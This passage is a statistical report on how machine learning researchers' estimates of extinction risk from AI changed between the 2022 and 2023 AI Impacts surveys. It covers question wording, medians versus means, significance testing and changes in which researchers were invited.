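# How machine learning researchers' answers on extinction risk from AI changed between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys

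## The two surveys and the questions they asked

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys of machine learning researchers about when AI will reach various abilities and how it will affect humanity. AI Impacts, a small nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California, ran it in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Some of the questions are about how likely advanced AI is to lead to human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. Journalists and campaigners often quote the answers.

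Researchers' median answers on extinction did not change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though OpenAI released ChatGPT in between and brought large language models to a mass audience. But Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) that on one question the mean answer fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Whether this means that researchers became less worried depends partly on what AI Impacts asked them.

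### AI Impacts and its funders

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Katja Grace founded AI Impacts in 2014, according to EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)*. Grace has worked on the survey since its first round and is its lead author. The organisation studies questions about the future of AI that bear on present decisions, and it writes for AI researchers, philanthropists and policy-makers. Its team grew from two full-time staff to seven during 2022, according to an end-of-year update by Stewart and Grace (2022).

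The people who run the survey also write about its subject. Stewart and Grace's list of the year's output includes two pieces by Grace, one giving counterarguments to the basic case that AI threatens human existence and the other arguing that people should take the idea of slowing AI down more seriously. A researcher who looked up the sender of the invitation could have found out roughly what the survey was about, though that doesn't show that the survey is skewed.

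AI Impacts expected a grant for the 2022 survey from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, but the exchange collapsed and the money never came. Paying the participants cost around $30,000, and AI Impacts was still looking for a funder to cover this in December 2022. Its general funders in that period were Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gave $546,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, which gave $364,893.

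Open Philanthropy recommended a separate grant of $345,000 for the 2023 survey and classed it under its work on potential risks from advanced AI. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) dates the award to August 2023. Grace and colleagues name Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as the funders. Both surveys therefore relied on donors who already took AI risk seriously.

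### Why people quote the figures

Part of the surveys' appeal is that the respondents had all recently published at leading machine learning venues, so a newspaper can report in one number what the people who build the technology think of its dangers. Size adds to the appeal, and AI Impacts announced the 2023 round as "probably the biggest ever survey of AI researchers".

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the results page for the earlier round, lists ten notable citations. Five are from *The New York Times*, and one each is from *The Economist*, Vox, Bloomberg and Politico. Nine of the ten date from 2023. The press took up these figures mostly after ChatGPT had made AI front-page news, although the researchers had answered before ChatGPT existed. A reader who came across the survey in the spring of 2023 could easily have mistaken it for a reaction to the new chatbots.

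Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and warn against treating the predictions as a reliable guide to the truth. A fall in the average answer would show at most that researchers thought the danger had shrunk.

### Dates and size

AI Impacts accepted answers to the earlier survey from 12 June to 3 August 2022 and had results online within a day of closing it. The later survey ran from 5 to 24 October 2023. Strictly, 5 October is the day the first announcement emails went out; the first invitations to fill in the questionnaire followed on 11 October, and most people got theirs on the 15th. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, not quite four months after the first survey closed and a little over ten months before the second began. (It was not the only event of those months, which also brought two widely signed open letters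 on AI safety and new moves towards regulation.)

The 2022 survey had 738 respondents and the 2023 survey had 2,778. AI Impacts kept most of the questions the same so that it could compare the two years' answers.

### The long-run impact question

The oldest of the relevant questions dates from 2016 and uses a term that AI Impacts defined for respondents, "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI. HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption", meaning that the machines must be possible but need not be in use. A system that outdid people at most office work but could not wire a house would not qualify.

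For the long-run impact question, respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and say how positive or negative they expected "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run". They divided 100% among five outcomes. The best was "extremely good", with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example, and the worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Between these came "on balance good", "more or less neutral" and "on balance bad". The figures of 14% and 9% are the mean probabilities that respondents gave to "extremely bad".

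Extinction is only an example of an extremely bad outcome in the question, so respondents' probabilities could also include other catastrophes, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship. The answers are also conditional on HLMI arriving. Someone who doubts that it ever will must still say what would happen if it did, and someone who comes to expect it twenty years sooner need not change their answer.

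### The direct extinction questions

In 2022 AI Impacts asked two questions it had not asked in 2016, to find out what respondents meant by "extremely bad". The answer to each was a single percentage, and neither question mentioned HLMI.

For the general extinction question, respondents estimated how likely "future AI advances" were to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 2022 questionnaire, which AI Impacts published in full, doesn't define disempowerment. Presumably most respondents took it to include futures in which humans survive but permanently lose any real say over what happens to them. The question also has no time limit, so a catastrophe five centuries away counts as much as one in 2040.

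The loss-of-control question was about the same outcome but a narrower cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". If a ruler deliberately used obedient AI to wipe out humanity, that would count towards the general question but not, on a natural reading, towards this one. A respondent's probability for loss of control therefore cannot logically be higher than their probability for AI advances in general.

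For 2023, AI Impacts wrote a third version, the 100-year question, which adds the words "within the next 100 years" to the general extinction question (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). The 2022 survey didn't include it, so it can't be used to measure change between the two years.

### Who received which question

AI Impacts meant everyone to answer the long-run impact question, but the question received fewer answers than the survey had respondents because AI Impacts also counted people who quit partway through.

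The 2023 survey gave nearly all respondents a direct question about extinction, while the 2022 survey gave one to only some. To keep the questionnaire to about 15 minutes, the 2023 survey gave many questions only to random subsets of respondents, and no one was supposed to get more than one of the direct extinction questions. Judging by the number of answers, about half got the general extinction question and a quarter got each of the others.

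| Question | What respondents put a probability on | Answers in 2022 | Answers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact | An "extremely bad" outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 559 | 2,704 |
| General extinction | Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances | 149 | 1,321 |
| Loss-of-control | Extinction or disempowerment caused by inability to control AI | 162 | 661 |
| 100-year | Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances within 100 years | not asked | 655 |

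Because respondents were allocated to questions at random, the people within one survey who got the general extinction question should differ from those who got the loss-of-control question only by luck, so a large gap between their answers probably comes from the wording. However, dividing respondents this way leaves each group small, especially in 2022. AI Impacts also notes about its own results that the narrower question can get a higher number than the general one, since different people answered the two.

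Everyone in the 2022 survey got a fresh draw of questions except people who had taken part in the 2016 survey or a related 2019 survey by other researchers. They received the same questions as before, so that AI Impacts could track the same individuals over time. Those questions had also been drawn at random.

### Median, mean and 10% share

There are three common ways to summarize the hundreds of answers to each question. Suppose five researchers put the chance of extinction at 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 34%.

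The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted from lowest to highest, here 5%. It doesn't depend on how far the other answers are from the middle, so if the most worried researcher had said 90% instead of 34%, the median would still be 5%.

The mean, or average, is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people. Here it is 50 divided by 5, or 10%. The researcher who said 34% accounts for more than two thirds of that sum. If that researcher lowered their answer to 14%, the mean would drop to 6% even though the other four answers stayed the same.

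The 10% share is the percentage of respondents who gave a probability of 10% or more. Two of the five did, so it is 40%. Small changes in answers near the cut-off can move the share, but changes that don't cross it have no effect. If the researcher at 10% slipped to 9%, the share would halve to 20%, while the mean would fall only from 10% to 9.8%. An answer of exactly 10% counts, although Grace and colleagues write "greater than 10%" in one passage on the direct questions. They use "at least" in their abstract and "10% or higher" in their chart label.

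So the mean can fall while the median stays the same. In the long-run impact question, each respondent's five probabilities sum to 100%, and so do the five means, apart from rounding. The five medians may not sum to 100%, because the middle respondent for one outcome may be a different person from the middle respondent for another.

### The comparisons across the two years

Excluding the 100-year question leaves three comparisons. The long-run impact question has by far the most answers in both years, and the much-quoted fall comes from it, but its wording mentions extinction only as an example. The general extinction question and the loss-of-control question are explicitly about extinction or disempowerment, but each has only about 150 answers from 2022, compared with many more from 2023.

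## What the answers were in 2022 and 2023

Answers clearly fell on only one of the three questions that AI Impacts asked in both years, the one about long-run impact. The mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome dropped by five percentage points, and the share of respondents who gave that outcome at least a 10% chance dropped by ten points. The means for the general extinction question and the loss-of-control question barely changed, and all three medians stayed the same.

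| Question | Year | Median | Mean | 10% share | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact ("extremely bad") | 2022 | 5% | 14% | 48% | 559 |
| Long-run impact ("extremely bad") | 2023 | 5% | 9% | 38% | 2,704 |
| General extinction | 2022 | 5% | 15.7% | | 149 |
| General extinction | 2023 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% | 1,321 |
| Loss-of-control | 2022 | 10% | 20.5% | | 162 |
| Loss-of-control | 2023 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% | 661 |
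| 100-year | 2023 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% | 655 |

The 2022 means for the direct extinction questions come from a table in the January 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts gave only the medians on its 2022 results page, and the journal article shows the means only as bars in a chart.

Two cells are empty because Grace and colleagues give the 10% share for the direct extinction questions only for 2023. This matters because the 10% share is where the long-run impact question shows its largest fall, and a reader of the paper can't check whether the questions about extinction itself show the same thing. (The anonymized answers are public, so anyone willing to work through them could fill the gap.)

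### The direct extinction questions

The medians limit how large the missing shares could have been. The general extinction question had 149 answers in 2022, and the median, the 75th in order of size, was 5%. So at most 74 people, just under 50%, answered 10% or more. In 2023, 47% did, so the share fell by at most about three points and may have risen.

On the loss-of-control question, the median answer in 2022 was 10%, so at least half of the 162 respondents gave 10% or more. In 2023, 51% did. The share giving 10% or more therefore rose by at most a point or two. It could have fallen by more than that, but the mean dropped by only 1.1 points, which makes a large fall less likely.

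The answers were also about as spread out in 2023 as in 2022. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, went from 22.1 to 23 points on the general extinction question and from 26.2 to 26 on the loss-of-control question. In both years, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 points on the general question and 29 on loss of control. Grace and colleagues call the two years' results "very similar", which seems right given these figures.

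This makes the fall on the long-run impact question harder to interpret. In 2022 its mean was 14%, close to the 15.7% for general extinction. In 2023 the means were 9% and 16.2%, so the gap grew from under two points to more than seven. AI Impacts assigned the general extinction question at random, so the gap is unlikely to have grown because a more worried group answered it. The wider gap is odd because the long-run impact question gives extinction as its example of an "extremely bad" outcome. Differences in wording may partly explain it.

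In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) took the first results as a sign that people who gave high numbers for "extremely bad" weren't just exaggerating lesser disasters, because answers to the explicit extinction questions were at least as high. Grace and colleagues similarly suggest, based on the 2023 answers, that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes respondents had in mind involved extinction or disempowerment. The medians in both years and the means in 2022 are consistent with this, but in 2023 the mean for extinction or disempowerment was almost twice the mean for all extremely bad outcomes together.

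Answers to the general extinction question did not fall between 2022 and 2023, which suggests that researchers had not become less worried about extinction. But the question had only 149 answers in 2022, so chance could have hidden a modest fall.

### How the mean can fall while the median stays at 5%

Suppose that the same ten researchers, A to J, had answered the long-run impact question in both years and had given these probabilities for "extremely bad":

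| Year | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 30% | 70% |
| 2023 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |

With ten answers, the median is halfway between the fifth and the sixth, which are both 5% in each year, so the median stays at 5%. The answers add up to 140 in 2022 and 90 in 2023, so the mean falls from 14% to 9%. The share of answers that are 10% or more falls from 40% to 30%.

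The six least worried researchers didn't change their answers, and the four most worried all lowered theirs. J's change accounts for most of the fall in the mean, and G's accounts for all of the fall in the share.

The surveys didn't track individual researchers from 2022 to 2023, so the figures can't show that any particular researcher became less worried. Most of the 2023 respondents must have been new, since the 2022 survey was much smaller.

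The real medians were also slow to change because people like round numbers. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave it at least 10%. One in five therefore answered from 5% up to just under 10%, and presumably most of these people wrote 5%. The median stays at 5% as long as the middle respondent is one of them.

The median answer in 2022 was 5%, but 48% of the 559 respondents answered 10% or more. If about a dozen of those who answered 5% had answered 10% instead, the median would have been 10%. The 2023 survey would then have shown the median falling by half, even though almost all the answers would have been the same. The unchanged median is therefore weak evidence that opinion did not change.

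The median was 10% for the loss-of-control question and 5% for the general extinction question, probably because the middle of the distribution lay close to the divide between those two answers, as Grace pointed out in 2022. Different people also answered the two questions. In 2023, 47% of respondents to the general question gave 10% or more, compared with 51% for the loss-of-control question. That small difference is enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

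### The most worried respondents

The means are much higher than the medians because some respondents gave very high probabilities. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that 1,321 researchers answered the general extinction question in 2023, and that the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. About one researcher in twenty therefore gave 70% or more, and their answers account for at least 3.5 percentage points of the 16.2% mean.

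Kauk's analysis covers only the general question in 2023, but the published figures show that most of the fall on the long-run impact question also came from the upper part of the scale. The mean fell by five points. If the only change had been that a tenth of respondents said 5% instead of 10%, the 10% share would have fallen by ten points but the mean by only half a point.

In 2022 a quarter of respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of 0%, and another 27% gave it more than 0% but less than 10%. That 27% contributed less than three points to the mean of 14%, so the other 48% must have given at least 22% on average. In 2023 the one in five who answered between 5% and 10% contributed at least one point to the mean of 9%, so the 38% who gave 10% or more can't have averaged more than about 21%.

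Those are the most extreme values the figures allow. If the people below 10% mostly gave low, round answers, the average among those at 10% or above fell from roughly 27% to roughly 20%. A smaller share of respondents also gave at least 10%.

It is less clear how many respondents gave very high answers in each year. Grace and colleagues report that one in ten respondents in 2023 put at least a 25% chance on an extremely bad outcome, but they don't give a figure for 2022.

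### Both extremes fell

"Extremely good" also lost ground. These are the results for all five outcomes:

| Outcome of HLMI | Mean 2022 | Mean 2023 | Median 2022 | Median 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 23% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 26% | 29% | 20% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 18% | 21% | 15% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 17% | 18% | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 14% | 9% | 5% | 5% |

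The means for the three moderate outcomes all rose, bringing their total from 61% to 68%. (The 2022 means add up to 99% because of rounding.) Each median rose by five points. Respondents in 2023 expected HLMI to have less dramatic effects than respondents in 2022 had. If respondents had simply become more optimistic, "extremely good" should have gained some of the probability that "extremely bad" lost.

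The mean for "extremely bad" outcomes fell five points and the mean for "extremely good" outcomes fell one. Grace and colleagues describe this as a slight fall in extreme outcomes of both kinds, which is accurate but makes the two changes sound more similar than they were. AI Impacts rounded the means to whole numbers, so the true fall in "extremely good" could be anything from almost nothing to almost two points.

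Answers also became somewhat more optimistic. The two good outcomes together rose from 50% to 52%, and the two bad ones fell from 31% to 27%. If the outcomes are scored from +2 for "extremely good" to −2 for "extremely bad", the average rose from about 0.3 in 2022 to 0.4 in 2023. This increase is a tenth of the distance between adjacent outcomes, and it depends on the arbitrary assumption that the outcomes are equally far apart. Anyone who thinks extinction is much more than twice as bad as an "on balance bad" future would see a larger improvement.

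Some of the probability that left "extremely bad" may have moved only as far as "on balance bad", whose mean rose by a percentage point, but the averages can't show whether it did.

In 2022, 25% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome a 0% chance. Neither AI Impacts' results page nor the paper gives this figure for 2023, but Grace and colleagues report that 64% of respondents gave more than 0% to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad". At most 36% can therefore have answered 0% for "extremely bad", so the share could have risen by up to eleven points, stayed the same or fallen.

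In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. A researcher can be excited about AI and also think it might be a catastrophe, which is one reason a single average is a poor guide to the mood of the field.

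### Common misreadings

The median of 5% is the probability given by the researcher in the middle, so about half of the respondents gave 5% or more. People sometimes misread it as the share of researchers who expect extinction, but AI Impacts never asked for a yes or no. The share who think extinction more likely than not is a separate figure. On the general extinction question, it was at least 5% in 2023, because about 5% of respondents gave a probability of 70% or more.

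In 2022, 48% of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10%. This does not mean that 48% believed AI would wipe out humanity, since someone who answers exactly 10% thinks some other outcome is nine times as likely.

On the long-run impact question, the share of participants who gave 10% or more was 48% in 2022 and 38% in 2023. On the loss-of-control question, it was at least 50% in 2022 and 51% in 2023. Comparing the 48% from 2022 with the 51% from 2023 mixes the two questions and makes it look as though concern rose. This is an easy mistake because AI Impacts usually reports the 2023 answers as a range across all four questions. AI Impacts wrote in its announcement that "a third to a half of participants gave 10% or more", and the range in the journal article's abstract is "between 38% and 51%". The 48% from 2022 lies inside that range, so a reader could also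 conclude that nothing had changed.

The abstract contains another 48% figure, the share of the optimists in 2023 who gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. It covers a different group of people from the 2022 figure and uses a different cut-off.

Confusing the median with the mean can make it look as if the answers changed a lot. The popular science site IFLScience reported 5% as the "mean prediction" in 2023, including for the 100-year question, where 5% was the median and the mean was 14.4%. A reader who compared that 5% with the 2022 mean of 14% would think the mean had fallen by almost two thirds.

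IFLScience also repeated the phrase "greater than 10%", which Grace and colleagues use in one passage for the shares of people who answered "10% or higher", as their chart labels them. The chart's wording must be correct, because the median answer to the loss-of-control question was exactly 10%. If 51% of people had answered more than 10%, the median would have been above 10% too. The difference matters because 10% is a popular answer, and leaving out everyone who gave it could lower the shares considerably.

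AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the finding of a median of at least 5% is "robust across question variants". This is true of the 2023 medians, which were 5% for three of the four questions and 10% for the fourth. The claim does not extend to the means, which ranged from 9% to 19.4%, so anyone quoting a mean needs to say which question it is from.

Grace and colleagues report that among respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, 71% put more than 10% on an extremely bad outcome. That figure is best not used. Another table gives a median of 5% for the people who had thought more about the issue. If both tables describe the same group, at least one of them is wrong, since a group can't have a median of 5% when most of its members answered above 10%. The 71% is also hard to reconcile with the 38% of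 all respondents who gave 10% or more. The table puts 1,113 people in this group and 621 in the group that had thought little, of whom 34% gave more than 10%. So about 1,000 people across the two groups gave more than 10%. But 38% of all 2,704 respondents is only about 1,030, so almost none of the remaining 970 could have given 10% or more.

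## Whether the fall is larger than chance would produce

Chance alone would almost never produce a fall as large as the one on the long-run impact question. The changes on the direct extinction questions are small enough that chance could easily explain them. But so few people answered those questions in 2022 that the surveys could also have missed a real fall of two or three points.

### Standard errors and confidence intervals

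If a different 559 researchers had answered in 2022, the mean and the 10% share would have been slightly different, even if opinion in the field were the same. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. For a mean, it is the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of the number of answers. For a share p of n people, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Quadrupling the number of respondents therefore only halves the standard error.

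A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of a survey's estimate, and this distance is the margin of error. If someone repeated the survey many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value for the whole population.

The change between two surveys has a standard error equal to the square root of the sum of the two surveys' squared standard errors. Dividing the change by this standard error gives z. If nothing has really changed, z is above 1.96 or below -1.96 about one time in twenty, and most researchers call a result outside that range statistically significant.

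Grace and colleagues draw standard errors as bars on their charts of these answers but don't print the values. The bars extend one standard error each way, so 95% intervals would be about twice as long. The figures below are this report's own calculations from the published means, shares, standard deviations and numbers of answers. They assume that both years' respondents were random samples of the same population, which is a simplification because AI Impacts invited authors from more venues in 2023 and most of those invited each year didn't reply.

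| Question and statistic | Change, in points | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact, 10% share | −10 | 2.3 | −14.5 to −5.5 |
| Long-run impact, mean | −5 | about 1 | about −7 to −3 |
| General extinction, mean | +0.5 | 1.9 | −3.3 to +4.3 |
| Loss-of-control, mean | −1.1 | 2.3 | −5.6 to +3.4 |

### The long-run impact question

The share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% is the easiest figure to test. It was 48% of 559 people in 2022, with a standard error of √(0.48 × 0.52 / 559), or 2.1 percentage points. In 2023 it was 38% of 2,704 people, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The standard error of the change is √(2.1² + 0.9²), or 2.3 points, so z is 10 / 2.3, or about 4.3. If opinion had stayed the same, a difference this large in either direction would occur less than once in 50,000 pairs of surveys.

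Rounding makes little difference. The preprint by Grace and colleagues gives the 2023 share as 37.8%, and even if the 2022 share was really 47.5%, z would still be 4.2.

A more serious worry is that people noticed this comparison because it was striking. The long-run impact question has five outcomes, and each can be summarized by a mean, a median or any number of shares, so something was likely to look unusual. Grace and colleagues registered their 2023 analysis in advance but don't mention in their paper whether the plan included this comparison. Still, even with twenty comparisons, the probability of a chance result this extreme would be at most twenty times one in 50,000, or only one in 2,500.

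Testing the change in the mean requires the standard deviations, which Grace and colleagues don't give for this question, but their maximum can be calculated. Answers between 0% and 100% that average 14% are most spread out when 14% of people answer 100% and everyone else answers 0%, which gives a standard deviation of about 35 points. For an average of 9%, the maximum is about 29. Even with these implausibly large values, the standard error of the change would be only 1.6 points and z would be 3.2.

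The real standard deviations must have been much smaller. In 2022, the general extinction question had a similar mean and a standard deviation of 22.1 points. If the long-run impact question had that standard deviation in both years, the standard error of the change would be about one point, and the true fall would probably be between three and seven points.

A few very worried people make the mean less stable. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that 9% of 2022 respondents gave "extremely bad" at least a 50% chance. That is about 50 people, and they contributed at least 4.5 points of the 14% mean. Another random draw of 559 researchers could easily have included seven more or seven fewer such people, which would have moved the mean by half a point or more. A five-point fall is much less likely to happen this way.

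The evidence that "extremely good" also fell is much weaker. Its mean dropped by one point, from 24% to 23%. A standard deviation can't be smaller than the distance between the mean and the median, which was 13 or 14 points for this outcome, so the margin of error on the change must be more than one point and is probably more than two. Chance could therefore explain the whole drop, as well as the one-point rise in "on balance bad". The three-point rises in "on balance good" and "more or less neutral" are probably real, because chance would be a good explanation only if the answers had standard deviations above 30 points.

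### The direct extinction questions

The standard error of the mean answer to the general extinction question is 1.8 points for 2022 (22.1 / √149) and 0.6 points for 2023 (23 / √1,321). The 95% margin of error on the change is therefore 3.8 points. The mean rose by half a point, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 4.3.

If the average researcher's probability had really fallen by three percentage points, a comparison of this size would have produced a statistically significant result about one time in three. For a five-point fall, it would have done so about three times in four.

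Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 149 answers to the general extinction question in 2022, so the larger sample in 2023 did little to reduce it. Even if every machine learning researcher in the world had answered the question in 2023, the margin of error would still have been 3.5 points. It would have been about 2.2 points if all 559 people who answered the long-run impact question in 2022 had also answered the extinction question.

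The loss-of-control question has a slightly larger margin, 4.5 points, and its interval just about includes a five-point fall. Different people answered the two questions, so the results are separate evidence and can be averaged. The average, weighted towards the more precise result, is a fall of 0.2 points with a margin of 2.9. The combined results from the direct questions are therefore compatible with a fall of up to about three points, but hard to reconcile with a fall of five.

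The mean answer fell by 5 points on the long-run impact question and rose by 0.5 on the general extinction question, a difference of 5.5 points. The standard error of that difference is about 2.2 points, and probably a little less, because the same people answered both questions and those worried about AI are likely to have given high numbers to both. A gap this large would arise by chance about once in a hundred times. The evidence isn't overwhelming, since the comparison was chosen after seeing the results, but it suggests that something other than chance caused the difference.

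The 10% share is less informative for the direct questions, because the margin of error on its change would be about 8.5 points for each. On the general extinction question, the share among people who answered fell by at most about three points, so the true fall could have been as large as 11 points. A ten-point fall like the one on the long-run impact question is therefore possible, although the means make it less likely.

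Small samples also made the difference between the two direct questions uncertain in 2022. Their means were 4.8 points apart with a standard error of 2.7, so AI Impacts reasonably suggested noise as an explanation. In 2023 the difference fell to 3.2 points, but the standard error was only 1.2, and chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The wording of the loss-of-control question therefore probably did lead to higher answers.

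### Round numbers and the median

Because answers cluster on round numbers, a median's confidence interval can stretch from one round number to the next. With 559 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the median runs from the 46th to the 54th percentile of the answers. On the long-run impact question in 2022, 52% of respondents answered below 10%, so the 54th percentile was at least 10%. The interval for the 2022 median therefore runs from 5% or slightly less to at least 10%.

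The 2023 median is much less sensitive to chance. With 2,704 answers, the interval for the median covers only the 48th to the 52nd percentile, and every answer between about the 42nd and 62nd percentiles was at least 5% and below 10%. AI Impacts reports that the 47.5th percentile was still 5%, while arguing that people who dropped out can't have affected the median much. On the direct questions, even the 45th percentile was 5%.

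The published medians are consistent with a fall in the whole population's median from 10% to 5% between the surveys, but also with a median of 5% throughout. The 2023 median might have stayed at 5% even if estimates had fallen further. About 210 of the people who answered 5% or more could have answered 1% instead without changing it.

Round numbers don't invalidate the test on the 10% share, because it only counts how many people answered 10% or more and how many answered less. But rounding may make the ten-point fall overstate the change in opinion. A researcher who thinks the risk is about 7% will probably write either 5% or 10%, and a slight change of mood may decide which. If many researchers were undecided between those answers in 2022, a small shift in opinion could have caused a fall in the share too large to be due to chance. The fall in the mean, though, is much too large for changes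 from 10% to 5% to explain.

### Published tests and reanalyses

Grace and colleagues tested whether researchers' forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones changed between 2022 and 2023, but they report no such test for the extinction answers.

The forecasts were analyzed with a bootstrapped version of Yuen's test, which compares trimmed means. A trimmed mean is the average after dropping a fixed proportion of the highest and lowest answers, often a fifth at each end. Bootstrapping draws many random samples from the answers to estimate how much the difference between the trimmed means would vary by chance.

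The test covered respondents who gave a year for a fixed probability, rather than a probability for a fixed year. The trimmed mean for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 12.5 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey, with an interval from 7.6 to 17.4 years. For the automation of all occupations, it was 37.5 years earlier, with an interval from 13 to 62 years. Of the 39 forecasts in the table, 13 changed by a statistically significant amount, compared with about two expected by chance, and all 13 moved to earlier dates.

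Trimming makes sense for forecasts of dates because some respondents wrote "never". Grace and colleagues converted that answer to 100 million years in 2023, and a single value that large would dominate an ordinary mean. Probabilities can't go above 100%, so a single answer can't dominate their mean in this way.

Trimming would also remove many of the answers that most affect the mean. In the invented example of ten researchers whose mean falls from 14% to 9%, the trimmed mean, which drops the two highest and two lowest answers, falls only from 6.7% to 5%. It excludes the two most worried researchers, who lowered their answers by a combined 40 points. Yuen's test would be a fair way to find out whether researchers in the middle of the range became less worried, but it is poorly suited to testing the fall in the ordinary mean.

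Other work with the raw data has addressed different questions. Kauk reproduced the 2023 mean, median and standard deviation that Grace and colleagues reported for the general extinction question, but compared researchers with language models rather than 2023 with 2022. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* is about when machines will be able to do all human work.

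AI Impacts has released the anonymized answers from both years, so the fall in the mean could easily be tested directly, for example with a permutation test. This would pool all 3,263 answers to the long-run impact question, split them at random into groups of 559 and 2,704 many thousands of times, and count how often the two groups' means differ by five points or more. The test would not require guessing the standard deviation, but like the calculations above, it would treat the two sets of respondents as interchangeable.

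## How the change in who answered affects the comparison

A significance test assumes that the 2022 and 2023 respondents were random draws from the same population, but they were not. In 2023, AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, and far fewer respondents quit partway through. In both years, more than four in five of the people invited did not respond. Any of these could make researchers look less worried in 2023 even if nobody had changed their mind.

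Neither the new venues nor the people who quit can explain the whole fall on the long-run impact question, though moderate effects from both could explain much of it. But the same changes also affected the direct extinction questions, where answers didn't fall.

### From author lists to answers

For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts started with everyone who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences. Another survey team wanted to contact the same people, so each author was randomly assigned to one of the two surveys. This left AI Impacts with half as many people to contact but didn't skew the sample.

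For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at those two conferences or in four other venues: ICLR, a third machine learning conference; AAAI and IJCAI, which cover AI more broadly; and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). It collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 92% of them.

| | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Venues | NeurIPS, ICML | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR |
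| Authors included | Random half | All |
| Addresses contacted | About 4,271 | 20,066, of which 18,459 worked |
| Respondents | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| Finished the survey | 536 (73% of respondents) | 2,650 (95% of respondents) |
| Answered the long-run impact question | 559 | 2,704 |

Grace and colleagues consider these response rates normal for a large survey of experts. They cite an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and the predicted rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. A normal response rate doesn't mean the results are unbiased, though, because other surveys can be biased too.

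The response rate fell slightly from 2022 to 2023, but the share of invited researchers who answered the long-run impact question rose from 13% to 15%, because a larger share of respondents reached the question and answered it.

### Payment and invitations

In 2023 AI Impacts tested whether payment would raise the response rate. It offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone, including those it had first offered nothing.

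Most of the 2022 respondents were also offered $50. Grace wrote in a March 2023 post for AI Impacts that the team had usually offered money, and had settled on $50 for the final round "after some experimentation". A member of the survey team commented under the post that payment probably hadn't changed the response rate much. The 2023 trial suggests otherwise, but both surveys mostly paid $50, so payment is unlikely to explain a difference between them.

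Other parts of the recruitment differed more. The 2022 survey was open for more than seven weeks, during which Grace sent small batches of invitations and varied the wording, logos and affiliations to see what worked. In 2023 nearly everyone got the invitation on the same day, after an announcement email, and had nine days to respond.

### The four added venues

Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 1,895 (58%) had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and the other 1,375 had published only at the added venues. These counts include 492 people who answered no questions, so the split among respondents may be slightly different.

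Grace and colleagues write that respondents from the original and the added venues "had similar opinions", citing a table of 38 comparisons. The two groups' forecasts are close, differing by less than seven months on 35 of the 38. But all the comparisons are about when AI will reach some milestone, and none is about extinction or the long-run impact of AI. In the January 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues wrote that opinions appeared very similar "where we checked", a qualification the journal article omits.

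If two groups of researchers agree about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, that is weak evidence that they agree about how dangerous it will be. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while the average probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell. Since the two estimates changed so differently between surveys, groups could also agree on one and disagree on the other.

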